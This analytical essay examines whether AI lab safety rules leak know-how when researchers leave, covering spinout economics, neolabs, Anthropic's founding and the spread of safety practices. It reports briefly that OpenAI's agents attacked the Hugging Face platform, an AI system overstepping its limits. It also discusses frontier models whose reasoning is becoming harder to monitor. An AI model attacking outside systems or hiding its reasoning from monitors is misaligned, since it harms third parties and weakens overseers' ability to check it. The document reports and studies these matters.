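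Rescuing a failing training run is the skill most like building a laser. A model's errors may suddenly increase during training because of a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or too high a learning rate. The engineers can return to an earlier saved copy and change something, or wait to see whether the model recovers. The wrong choice wastes expensive computing time, and people get better at choosing with practice. A rival doesn't need the constrained lab's staff for this, because it can hire from any company that trains large models or let its own engineers learn on smaller runs.

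Judgement about what to try probably takes longest to acquire, and a rival can get it only by hiring people who have it or giving its own people years of practice. Some of it may stay behind when a researcher leaves. Senior colleagues at the weapons laboratories repeatedly reviewed each design, so the judgement belonged partly to the group. A researcher who excelled in one team could do less well in another.

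Researchers who leave can recruit former colleagues, so one departure can lead to several. They know who did the important work, which a long list of authors doesn't show, and may know who is unhappy. Axios notes that one or two key hires can help bring in more, while a major departure can prompt others. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel moved to Anthropic soon after John Jumper did, which fits this pattern, though they may have had reasons of their own. Money can also attract researchers, as Meta's recruiting in 2025 showed. If a safety rule drives out the first person and friends follow, their moves are leakage too, even if the rule never bothered them.

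### Does the new employer learn, or only the recruit?

Economists have long expected firms to learn from the people they hire. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that staff spread information when they change firms, and that legal property rights are "only a partial barrier" because an item of information is hard to define sharply. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found in 1999 that knowledge tends to flow more locally in regions where people move more between local firms. In *Learning-by-hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu found that the patents of engineers who moved from American to foreign firms built on their old employers' ideas more often than their new colleagues' patents did.

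These studies can't easily show that hiring caused the difference, because firms tend to hire people whose work they already find useful. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tried to correct for this. They took 3,976 US patents, applied for between 1981 and 1990, each by a single inventor who later changed firms, and matched each with a patent from the same year and technical class whose inventor did not move. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move, using citations as an imperfect sign that an inventor had used an earlier idea.

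| Average citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patents of the inventor it hired | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Matched patents of inventors who stayed | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Citations to the recruits' patents rose by 0.0256 a year and citations to the matched patents by 0.0010, so about 0.0246 of the rise is associated with the move. After allowing for fixed differences between patents, the working paper estimates the increase at 202%. The published version, Singh and Agrawal (2011), gives 219%. Comparing the two groups only after the move would have given 484%, because the firms already cited their future recruits' patents more than the matched patents before hiring them.

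The working paper also breaks down the extra citations by who made them. In a more closely matched sample, the recruits themselves made about 46%, people who had invented with them made about 22%, and everyone else at the firm made 32%. The authors expected the recruits' share to fall quickly as colleagues learned from them, but it stayed above a third for at least eight years. Firms do learn from the people they hire, but much of the gain comes from recruits continuing their own work. If AI labs are similar, a rival that hires a pretraining researcher mainly gains the work of that person and a few close colleagues, and could lose much of it when the researcher moves again.

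Singh and Agrawal are careful about causation, since something else might lead a firm to hire an inventor and start using the inventor's ideas at the same time. Patents are also a limited guide to AI. A patent publishes the idea, so the study measures how much more a firm used an idea it could already read about after hiring its inventor. Failed experiments and learning rates rarely appear in patents, partly because a lab would have to disclose them and would struggle to tell whether a rival was using them. Facts like these may spread through a new lab much faster than the citation figures suggest, because a recruit can pass them on in a sentence. The study also used only patents with one inventor, while large teams train frontier models.

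Papers have also become a poorer guide to what researchers know. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers through US employment records over two decades. Those who left universities for industry then published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than similar researchers who changed universities. But the move raised their chance of patenting by only 6 percentage points, so the 530% increase probably starts from a low base. Much of what AI researchers do in industry probably appears in neither papers nor patents.

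Knowledge can also flow back to the lab that lost the researcher. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees were later more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. Former colleagues may stay in touch, or the old firm may follow the new one's work more closely. This might let a constrained lab recover a little of what it loses, though frontier labs publish less than chip firms patented.

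### The architectures that labs now guard

The secrets that labs protect most strictly suggest what they think a rival could use. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking such information, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company fired them a week later.

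The dispute grew out of a safety worry about chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer and that researchers can read for signs of trouble. By August, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal that companies should not pursue designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and removed company secrets before sharing it. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI then began to investigate the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies it.

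OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company did not say what information they had mishandled.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation for their firing. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak told the Journal that the company cited his contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels. According to the Associated Press (2026), the third party was METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.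 Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

Without OpenAI's evidence, nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Its worry about such leaks is easier to understand, because the gist of a new architecture fits in a short message. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the press report "confused" but worried that it could start a race to build models that people can't monitor. A rival may need only to believe that a design works, as with the French and the British bomb.

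Anthropic has made a similar distinction. In the autumn of 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, hardware and internal tools much like an employee's. It told its staff to share information with them, except for categories such as "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak. This secrecy harms safety, since outside evaluators learn less about the systems they are checking.

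### How fast the knowledge ages

A secret is worth only the time a rival would otherwise need to discover it. Because the leading American labs are so closely matched, a particular architecture or learning rate probably loses most of its value within months. If a rival would find it in five months anyway, and the recruit takes three months to resign and start work, the rival gains two months. Some employers therefore use garden leave, a paid gap between jobs during which such knowledge loses value. A training pause hurts the constrained lab because its plans keep losing value while it can't use them, and someone who leaves during the pause might help a rival use them first.

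Skill in running large experiments and judgement about what to try should last longer. The weapons designers spent up to ten years acquiring theirs, and Singh and Agrawal's inventors were still building on their old ideas after eight years, though mostly in fields that move more slowly than AI. Judgement can still become outdated when methods change, so someone with excellent instincts about pretraining would be worth less to a rival if most progress began to come from elsewhere.

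AI systems that do much of the research could make a researcher who changes employers either more or less valuable. If a rival's systems can cheaply repeat failed experiments and search for good settings, the rival has less need of someone who remembers the answers. However, Axios reports that companies are placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct such work, even as they race to automate more of it. Compute remains scarce when AI systems write the code, so the choice of experiments matters more. A researcher who directs a hundred agents and chooses slightly better experiments makes all the agents' work more useful.

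The weapons laboratories faced a milder version of this change. Their designers went from hand calculators to programs of up to a million lines, but by their own account still relied on the judgement of a few dozen people. Those programs only worked out the consequences of designs that people had proposed. AI systems that propose good experiments themselves would replace more of what a senior researcher offers. The value of each researcher who moves therefore probably rises while AI systems still need direction, and falls once they can choose experiments well on their own. Even before then, researchers who leave can't take their old lab's internal AI systems with them, so they may achieve less at a rival with weaker systems.

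## What have the labs founded by leavers become?

Some leavers start their own companies instead of joining a rival. Such a company is a spinout if its founders have just left a firm in the same field. Anthropic is the most successful spinout in AI so far, and dozens more have opened since 2024. The press calls these newer ones neolabs, meaning companies that put long-term research ahead of early sales.

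Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs that opened over two years and raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released anything commercial. Only slightly more than half had published code, often just as a research demonstration.

Funding is concentrated in a few companies. The Economist puts the funding of Safe Superintelligence, a lab run by a former OpenAI chief scientist, at $8 billion. If the $23 billion includes that sum, Safe Superintelligence has more than a third of the total, and the other 28 companies have raised about $540 million each on average. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab* gives larger figures, more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion, but these cover three years, and the firm invests in neolabs.

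Not every neolab was founded by people who left a frontier lab. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford before he started Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. So the 29 neolabs are an upper limit on the number of labs that leavers founded in that period.

### Why people leave to start a rival

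Economists studied spinouts in other industries long before AI labs had any. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reports that spinouts make up more than 20% of new entrants in many innovative industries. Spinouts also do better than most other new firms. The chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor produced 24 spinouts, including Intel.

Klepper and Thompson found that many founders of leading car, chip and laser firms had left their old employers after losing an argument there. The laser maker Spectra-Physics, for example, studied a miniature version of its helium-neon laser and decided not to pursue it. A research manager who had worked on the project disagreed and left to found Uniphase, whose small lasers made hand-held scanners possible.

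In their model, a firm tries to choose a strategy, *x*, as close as possible to an unknown best strategy, θ. The firm is worth *A* − (*x* − θ)², where *A* is its value if it gets the strategy exactly right. Each manager regularly receives imperfect evidence about θ, reports it honestly to the others and revises an estimate of θ. The firm then adopts an average of the managers' estimates, weighted by each manager's influence.

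If a manager's estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ, the manager expects the firm to lose Δ² in value by not following the estimate. If starting a new firm costs *k*, the manager leaves once Δ² reaches *k*.

People who share all their evidence and trust it equally should end up agreeing, so Klepper and Thompson have to explain why the disagreement lasts. They assume that one manager has better information than the others and knows it, while the others treat everyone's evidence as equally good. In an earlier model, they assumed instead that the manager was overconfident, which would lead to much the same behavior. So when someone resigns over a disagreement, the employer can't tell from the resignation alone who was right.

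This model applies easily to a safety rule, with *x* as the length of a training delay. In an invented example, everyone at a lab thinks three months is best except one researcher, who thinks there should be no delay. If the researcher has 10% of the influence, the lab delays for 2.7 months and Δ² is about 7.3. If the researcher has 40%, the lab delays for 1.8 months and Δ² is about 3.2. When *k* is 5, the researcher leaves in the first case and stays in the second.

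Staff who lose influence should be more likely to leave, and Klepper and Thompson cite evidence that spinouts become more common around the time a firm gets a new owner or a chief executive from outside. So a delay that an owner imposes should drive out more people than the same delay would if staff had helped choose it. Generous investors lower *k*, so smaller disagreements should be enough to make people leave. A law that applied the same delay to every lab would remove disagreement over the delay as a reason to leave, because a founder would have to delay too.

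The model squares the gap, so its direction doesn't matter. If the lab chooses a three-month delay, a researcher who wants six months has as much reason to leave as one who wants none. A safety rule can therefore lead people to found spinouts whether they think it is too weak or too strict.

Klepper and Thompson also found that the best-performing firms produce the most spinouts and usually the best ones, so a rule that applies only to the leading labs would still cover the exits likely to matter most. In several industries, a firm's rate of spinouts rose until it was about 14 years old and then fell. OpenAI is nearly 11 and Anthropic nearly 6, so by that pattern both have years of rising spinout rates ahead, although most of the evidence comes from manufacturing.

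The model leaves out some of what matters about safety. Its managers all want the same thing and disagree only about facts, whereas people at AI labs also disagree about how much risk to other people is acceptable, and sharing evidence may not settle that disagreement. The model also counts only the firm's value. Most of the benefit of a safety rule goes to people outside the firm, so a founder who is wrong about the danger could still build a valuable company. Klepper and Thompson also deliberately ignore competition between the spinout and its parent, which is the main worry about leakage.

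Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many founders leave to continue an old idea their employer is abandoning. Xerox, for instance, gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff founded a company that kept making them. A lab that stops a line of research for safety reasons puts its researchers in a similar position.

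### From Anthropic to Thinking Machines

**Anthropic (2021).** Dario Amodei, then vice-president of research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, some of whom had built the language model GPT-3. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders wanted more caution, and their choice was close to the one Klepper and Thompson describe.

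The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic later adopted the scaling policy and handed control of its board to outsiders. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, about a year after it opened, but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. It said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. Anthropic listed on the stock market less than six years after its founding.

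Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had co-written an influential DeepMind study of how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They wanted a European company that would let people download its models, while OpenAI and Google kept their best ones closed. They did not say they left to escape safety rules.

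Mistral was at first more committed to openness than to safety. In September 2023, about five months after its founding, it released a small model that anyone could download and that beat a larger Meta model on the tests Mistral reported. Mistral's notes warned that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms. The company lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the European Union negotiated its AI Act, but it later signed voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In September 2025, investors led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Mistral's three founders did not leave large labs over safety, but the company shows how quickly a few people with recent experience at such labs can produce a competitive small model.

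**Safe Superintelligence (2024).** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and started Safe Superintelligence a month later, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but did not name a particular safety dispute, so it is unclear how far safety drove Sutskever's exit.

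Sutskever's new company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities. By January 2026 it still had no product to sell. On a podcast two months earlier, Sutskever had said only that he had promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. His co-founder Daniel Gross left in mid-2025 and joined Meta. Investors have continued to back the lab, which had raised $3 billion by January and later received another $5 billion from Nvidia. Outsiders have very little basis for judging whether safety is in fact ahead at a lab that releases nothing.

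**Thinking Machines Lab (2025).** Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched this lab with several former colleagues. When she resigned from OpenAI, she said she wanted time to explore on her own and did not mention a safety dispute. The lab promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share code, data and methods with outside safety researchers. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. About eight months after its launch, it released Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers customise existing models.

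Thinking Machines' founders then began to leave. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026. Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Fortune reports that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told her staff that Zoph had warned Murati on the Monday that he might leave, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics that the press had attributed to Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave.

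Low (2026) reports that these departures rattled investors and that the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire a single AI expert. Even so, Thinking Machines was seeking funding at a valuation of about $50 billion. Know-how that leaves a large lab can thus return within a year or two, along with whatever the founders learned in between. If the founders left because of a safety rule, their return to the constrained lab would undo some of the leakage, while a move to a third lab would spread the know-how further.

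### Two labs that aim to automate AI research

**Mirendil (2026).** Behnam Neyshabur, who led a scientific reasoning team at Anthropic, and Harsh Mehta, a senior research scientist there, left in December 2025. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* mentions no dispute with Anthropic. Neyshabur and Mehta want to build models that anyone can use and that can improve themselves with little human involvement, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Neither report describes any safety commitments.

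Mirendil had just over 20 employees in September 2026 and planned to release its main model, for engineering and research, by early 2027. Инк notes that Mirendil has much less money and computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, and is betting that automation will make development cheaper. It raised $200 million in the summer at a $1 billion valuation and announced another $1 billion on 12 November, according to Chen in *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A Tests Whether Small Teams Can Run Frontier*. Nvidia is an investor, and Google agreed in August to let Mirendil train models on its specialised chips.

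**Discovery Loop (2026).** Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found this company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. They announced it on 5 August. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that on the same day Alphabet, Google's parent company, reorganised its AI division and Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role there. Fortune (2026) reports that Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company gives the team more room. He did not complain about safety rules at Google.

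Discovery Loop aims to automate the experimental loop of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, judging the result and learning from it. It will start with machine-learning research and use its systems on its own work before offering them to others. "We're going to be our own first customers", Dean wrote in the launch announcement. Jacobs, whose firm Radical Ventures co-led the investment, republished the announcement. Like Anthropic, Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form does not require a company to adopt any safety rules.

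*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) is the first account of the company's progress. In four months the company raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people. Its engineers built their own systems for storing code and data and for scheduling work on the computing cluster. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on the company's models and infrastructure. Dean describes the company's mission and hiring but mentions no safety policy.

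The 5,000 loops amount to about 42 a day since the launch, or roughly one a day for each current employee. The figure is hard to interpret because Dean does not define a loop, which might be a small code change followed by an automatic test or a training run that takes days. Dean also claims that each employee is at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere, but Infobae points out that the company has published no data to support this. The company has also not named a product or a release date.

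Other leavers have founded labs with the same aim. Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million with fewer than 30 staff and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its founders include former leaders from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying he could no longer do fundamental research there. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he wants to build the world's most automated AI lab. Together, Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Recursive have raised about $3 billion and have fewer than about 100 staff.

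These labs have chosen the activity that larger labs have begun to slow. Neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor OpenAI's September pause applies to Mirendil or Discovery Loop.

On the available evidence, both labs are examples of background diffusion, not leakage. Mirendil's founders left Anthropic eleven months before Anthropic announced its delay. Dean's team left Google before OpenAI's September pause, which did not affect Google anyway. Both labs could still make future leakage easier, because a researcher who dislikes Anthropic's delay can now join a well-funded company with the right purpose instead of founding one. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, *k* has fallen to roughly the cost of changing jobs.

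How much the small labs add to capability depends on whether their methods work on large models. They can't afford the largest training runs, so their best contribution would probably be a better way to choose and run experiments. A larger lab might then copy or license that method, or hire the founders to get it. Dean writes that his company already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations", but outsiders can't check this.

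Jeff Clune, a researcher at Recursive, makes the best case for this kind of work in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He argues that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should work on it. He adds that the same methods can make AI safer, since he and colleagues have used automated search to find surprising failures in existing models. His argument is strongest if self-improving AI will arrive at the current pace no matter who works on it, because otherwise each new lab whose founders believe it is inevitable brings it closer.

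Klepper and Thompson note that parent firms often try to discourage spinouts with lawsuits or restrictive contracts. Alphabet instead invested in Discovery Loop at its founding and supplies it with computing power. It also rents chips to Mirendil, and its venture arm GV has invested in Recursive. Nothing suggests that Alphabet did this to get around its own safety reviews. But Google's reviews cover only its own models, so Alphabet can now profit from work done outside them.

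### Which rules apply to a lab of 43 people?

Few of today's rules apply to companies of this size. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers that meet both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally.

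A neolab could cross the computing threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, about an eighth of what Discovery Loop has raised. If it crossed the threshold, Discovery Loop would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Without the required revenue, it would not have to publish a framework or assess the risks of internal use. Alphabet's revenue would count only if Alphabet controlled the company, and nothing published suggests that it does.

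The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But most duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. A lab that uses its own systems before selling them can therefore do so heavily for months before these duties apply. Safe Superintelligence, which has so far sold nothing, is in a similar position.

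None of these laws would make even a large lab slow down. They mostly require companies to publish information, assess risks and report incidents, while the delays of 2026 were the labs' own decisions. A small lab could also choose to delay, but it has less to gain because it has few customers, its models are not yet at the frontier, and its investors funded it to move quickly.

Some commercial terms slow small labs. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products, and other large developers have similar terms. A neolab that trains models may therefore have to automate its research with its own models or open-weight ones. These terms are meant to protect revenue, but they may currently restrain self-improvement work at neolabs more than any safety law does.

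### Did Anthropic's founding make AI safer?

Anthropic is the best test of what happens when researchers leave a lab over safety, because its founders left to be more careful and it has had almost six years to have an effect.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that powerful AI was coming whether or not the founders left OpenAI. GPT-3 had already shown that larger models were more capable, and OpenAI had Microsoft's money to build them. Starting their own lab put some of the people who best knew how to train large models in a company where cautious people made the decisions. They could then test safety methods on frontier models, which a university or charity could not afford to train. Some rivals later published similar safety policies. Staff who thought another lab too careless could also move to Anthropic, as Jan Leike did in 2024. When Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026, the heads of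 three rival labs backed him. They would have been less likely to back an outside critic.

Critics can reply that in 2020 one company had most of this know-how, and after the exit two did. Each could then raise money by pointing to the other, and each had a reason to fear falling behind. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, but within a few years it was releasing models as capable as anyone's. If Shaya Zarkesh is right, its leaders' sincerity made the fear of falling behind harder to resist. Anthropic has also started to produce spinouts, including Mirendil, which Anthropic's safety policy does not cover.

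Klepper and Thompson's model suggests a further drawback, which is that a lab becomes a little less cautious when cautious researchers leave. If a researcher with 10% of the influence wants a six-month delay and everyone else wants three months, the lab delays for 3.3 months while the researcher stays and for three months after the researcher leaves. The effect may have been larger at OpenAI, which lost several of its most senior safety-minded staff at once.

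Anthropic's contribution to capability is visible in its models, revenue and share price. Its contribution to safety is harder to judge, because it depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it, which nobody can observe, and on policies that companies adopted voluntarily and can loosen, as Anthropic has. But the strongest version of the critics' case, that Anthropic started the race, doesn't fit the dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, and might well have done so even if Amodei had never left. The exit more probably sped up a race that was already likely, and whether that was worth it depends largely on how much of Anthropic's safety practice its rivals use.

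## Do safety practices move with people too?

Researchers who change employers take safety methods with them as well as capability know-how, so a rival that hires a careful researcher may become more careful. That would offset some of the harm from leakage. But researchers publish safety methods more readily than architectures, and a rival can often adopt a published method without hiring anyone. The histories of training on human feedback, written capability thresholds, and keeping a model's reasoning readable suggest how much the spread of these practices depended on researchers changing jobs.

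### Training on human feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots without a programmed score. A person compared two one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices by scoring the clips. If it scored them 2 and 1, it predicted that the person would pick the first with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The researchers trained the system to get high scores from this network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

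OpenAI and DeepMind shared the method from the start. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They published the equations and even the instructions they gave the people comparing clips.

Five years later, Amodei and Tom Brown, another of the six authors, were at Anthropic. They and their colleagues applied the approach to a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), with people comparing written answers instead of clips. The team thought only three steps were essential, all of them in the 2017 paper: collecting the comparisons, training the predictor, and training the model against the predictor.

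Labs without Anthropic's founders also trained language models on human feedback. OpenAI used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and Google trained its LaMDA chatbot on human ratings in a somewhat different way. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, and Meta mixed them with its own data to train the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. Amodei and Brown probably saved Anthropic some time, since it had a working assistant about a year after it opened, but the method would have spread without their move.

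Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread easily because it made models better products, which even a company with no interest in safety would want. Bai and colleagues found that the training hurt small models on standard tests but improved larger ones on almost all of them. Raters preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

Using the method doesn't ensure that a lab trains for safety, though, because the model learns whatever the raters reward. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness by asking workers to provoke bad answers. A predictor trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and models trained only to be helpful were far easier to lead into harmful replies. According to Bai and colleagues, InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. A rival can therefore copy the technique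 and leave that training out. Anthropic later published an attempt to make harmlessness training cheaper. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with a purely helpful model and used feedback from an AI system instead of human raters to make it harmless.

### Written capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first full policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting development at a "critical" level of risk until its safeguards improve (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

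The order of publication suggests that the later frameworks imitated Anthropic's, but no public account credits them to staff hired from Anthropic. People who had changed jobs did help with Anthropic's framework. The company thanked ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, for its help with the policy. That group began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

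Governments also pushed companies to write safety frameworks. Britain asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. Google published its own a few days before the Seoul meeting. California now requires large developers to have one, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a second document that applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's regulatory obligations. Frameworks therefore spread mostly through publication and official pressure. The laws require companies to write frameworks and follow them, but let the companies decide how strict to make them.

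### Readable reasoning

People had a larger role in the effort to keep chain of thought readable. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI to study whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Mikita Balesni came from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and Jasmine Wang from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them, the three recall that before joining they had started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry. OpenAI could have read their argument without hiring them, but hiring them gave it people who would work on the problem full-time and press the case internally.

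That wasn't enough to preserve the practice. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning in OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and the three write that this is happening to frontier models generally. To keep reasoning readable, a lab has to turn down designs that hide it, even when those designs are more capable. A lab that does this alone may fall behind labs that use them, so Balesni was working on limits that several companies would accept together. OpenAI isn't bound by the three researchers' recommendations, which include not making models any harder to monitor, though it said it agreed with them, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

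### From Superalignment to Anthropic

The best-known transfer of safety staff between labs began after OpenAI broke a promise to its Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years.

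Half a dozen people familiar with the team that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to that share. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Staff could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

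Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that attempt. A dissenting source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team still published a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, which tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's exit became public. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Quartz quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more weight on testing the models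 it was building than on theories about controlling future ones.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Data Phoenix reported that he would lead work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check), weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. This was close to the Superalignment team's agenda, and he was hiring. Nothing published shows how much compute his new team received.

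The work also continued at OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) records who had signed a staff letter by 28 July 2026 and where they worked. The signers include five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong study. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had gone to Anthropic, while Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still at OpenAI, where Baker managed research on monitorability and alignment. So two years after the team's breakup, both labs had former members doing alignment research, though OpenAI had lost the team's leaders.

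### Who is left to object?

The loss of the team's leaders mattered more than the number of people who left. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute. If cautious senior staff keep moving to the same lab, other labs lose the people most able to win such arguments.

Anthropic was already benefiting when Fortune (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals recruit. Comparable figures on the size and turnover of safety teams in 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public, and the labs would probably disagree about who counts as safety staff. The staff letter, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development, is a rough substitute. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of its signatures, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

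| Lab | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Signatures if all three labs had signed at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 232 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 437 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 426 |

Anthropic supplied more than twice as many signatures as it would have if staff at each company had signed at the same rate. The gap fits the idea that cautious people gather there, but Anthropic's chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter, so its staff risked little by signing. Some may also have become cautious after they joined. The Google row probably overstates DeepMind's share, since it includes people from other parts of Google. thezvi also noticed that xAI was missing.

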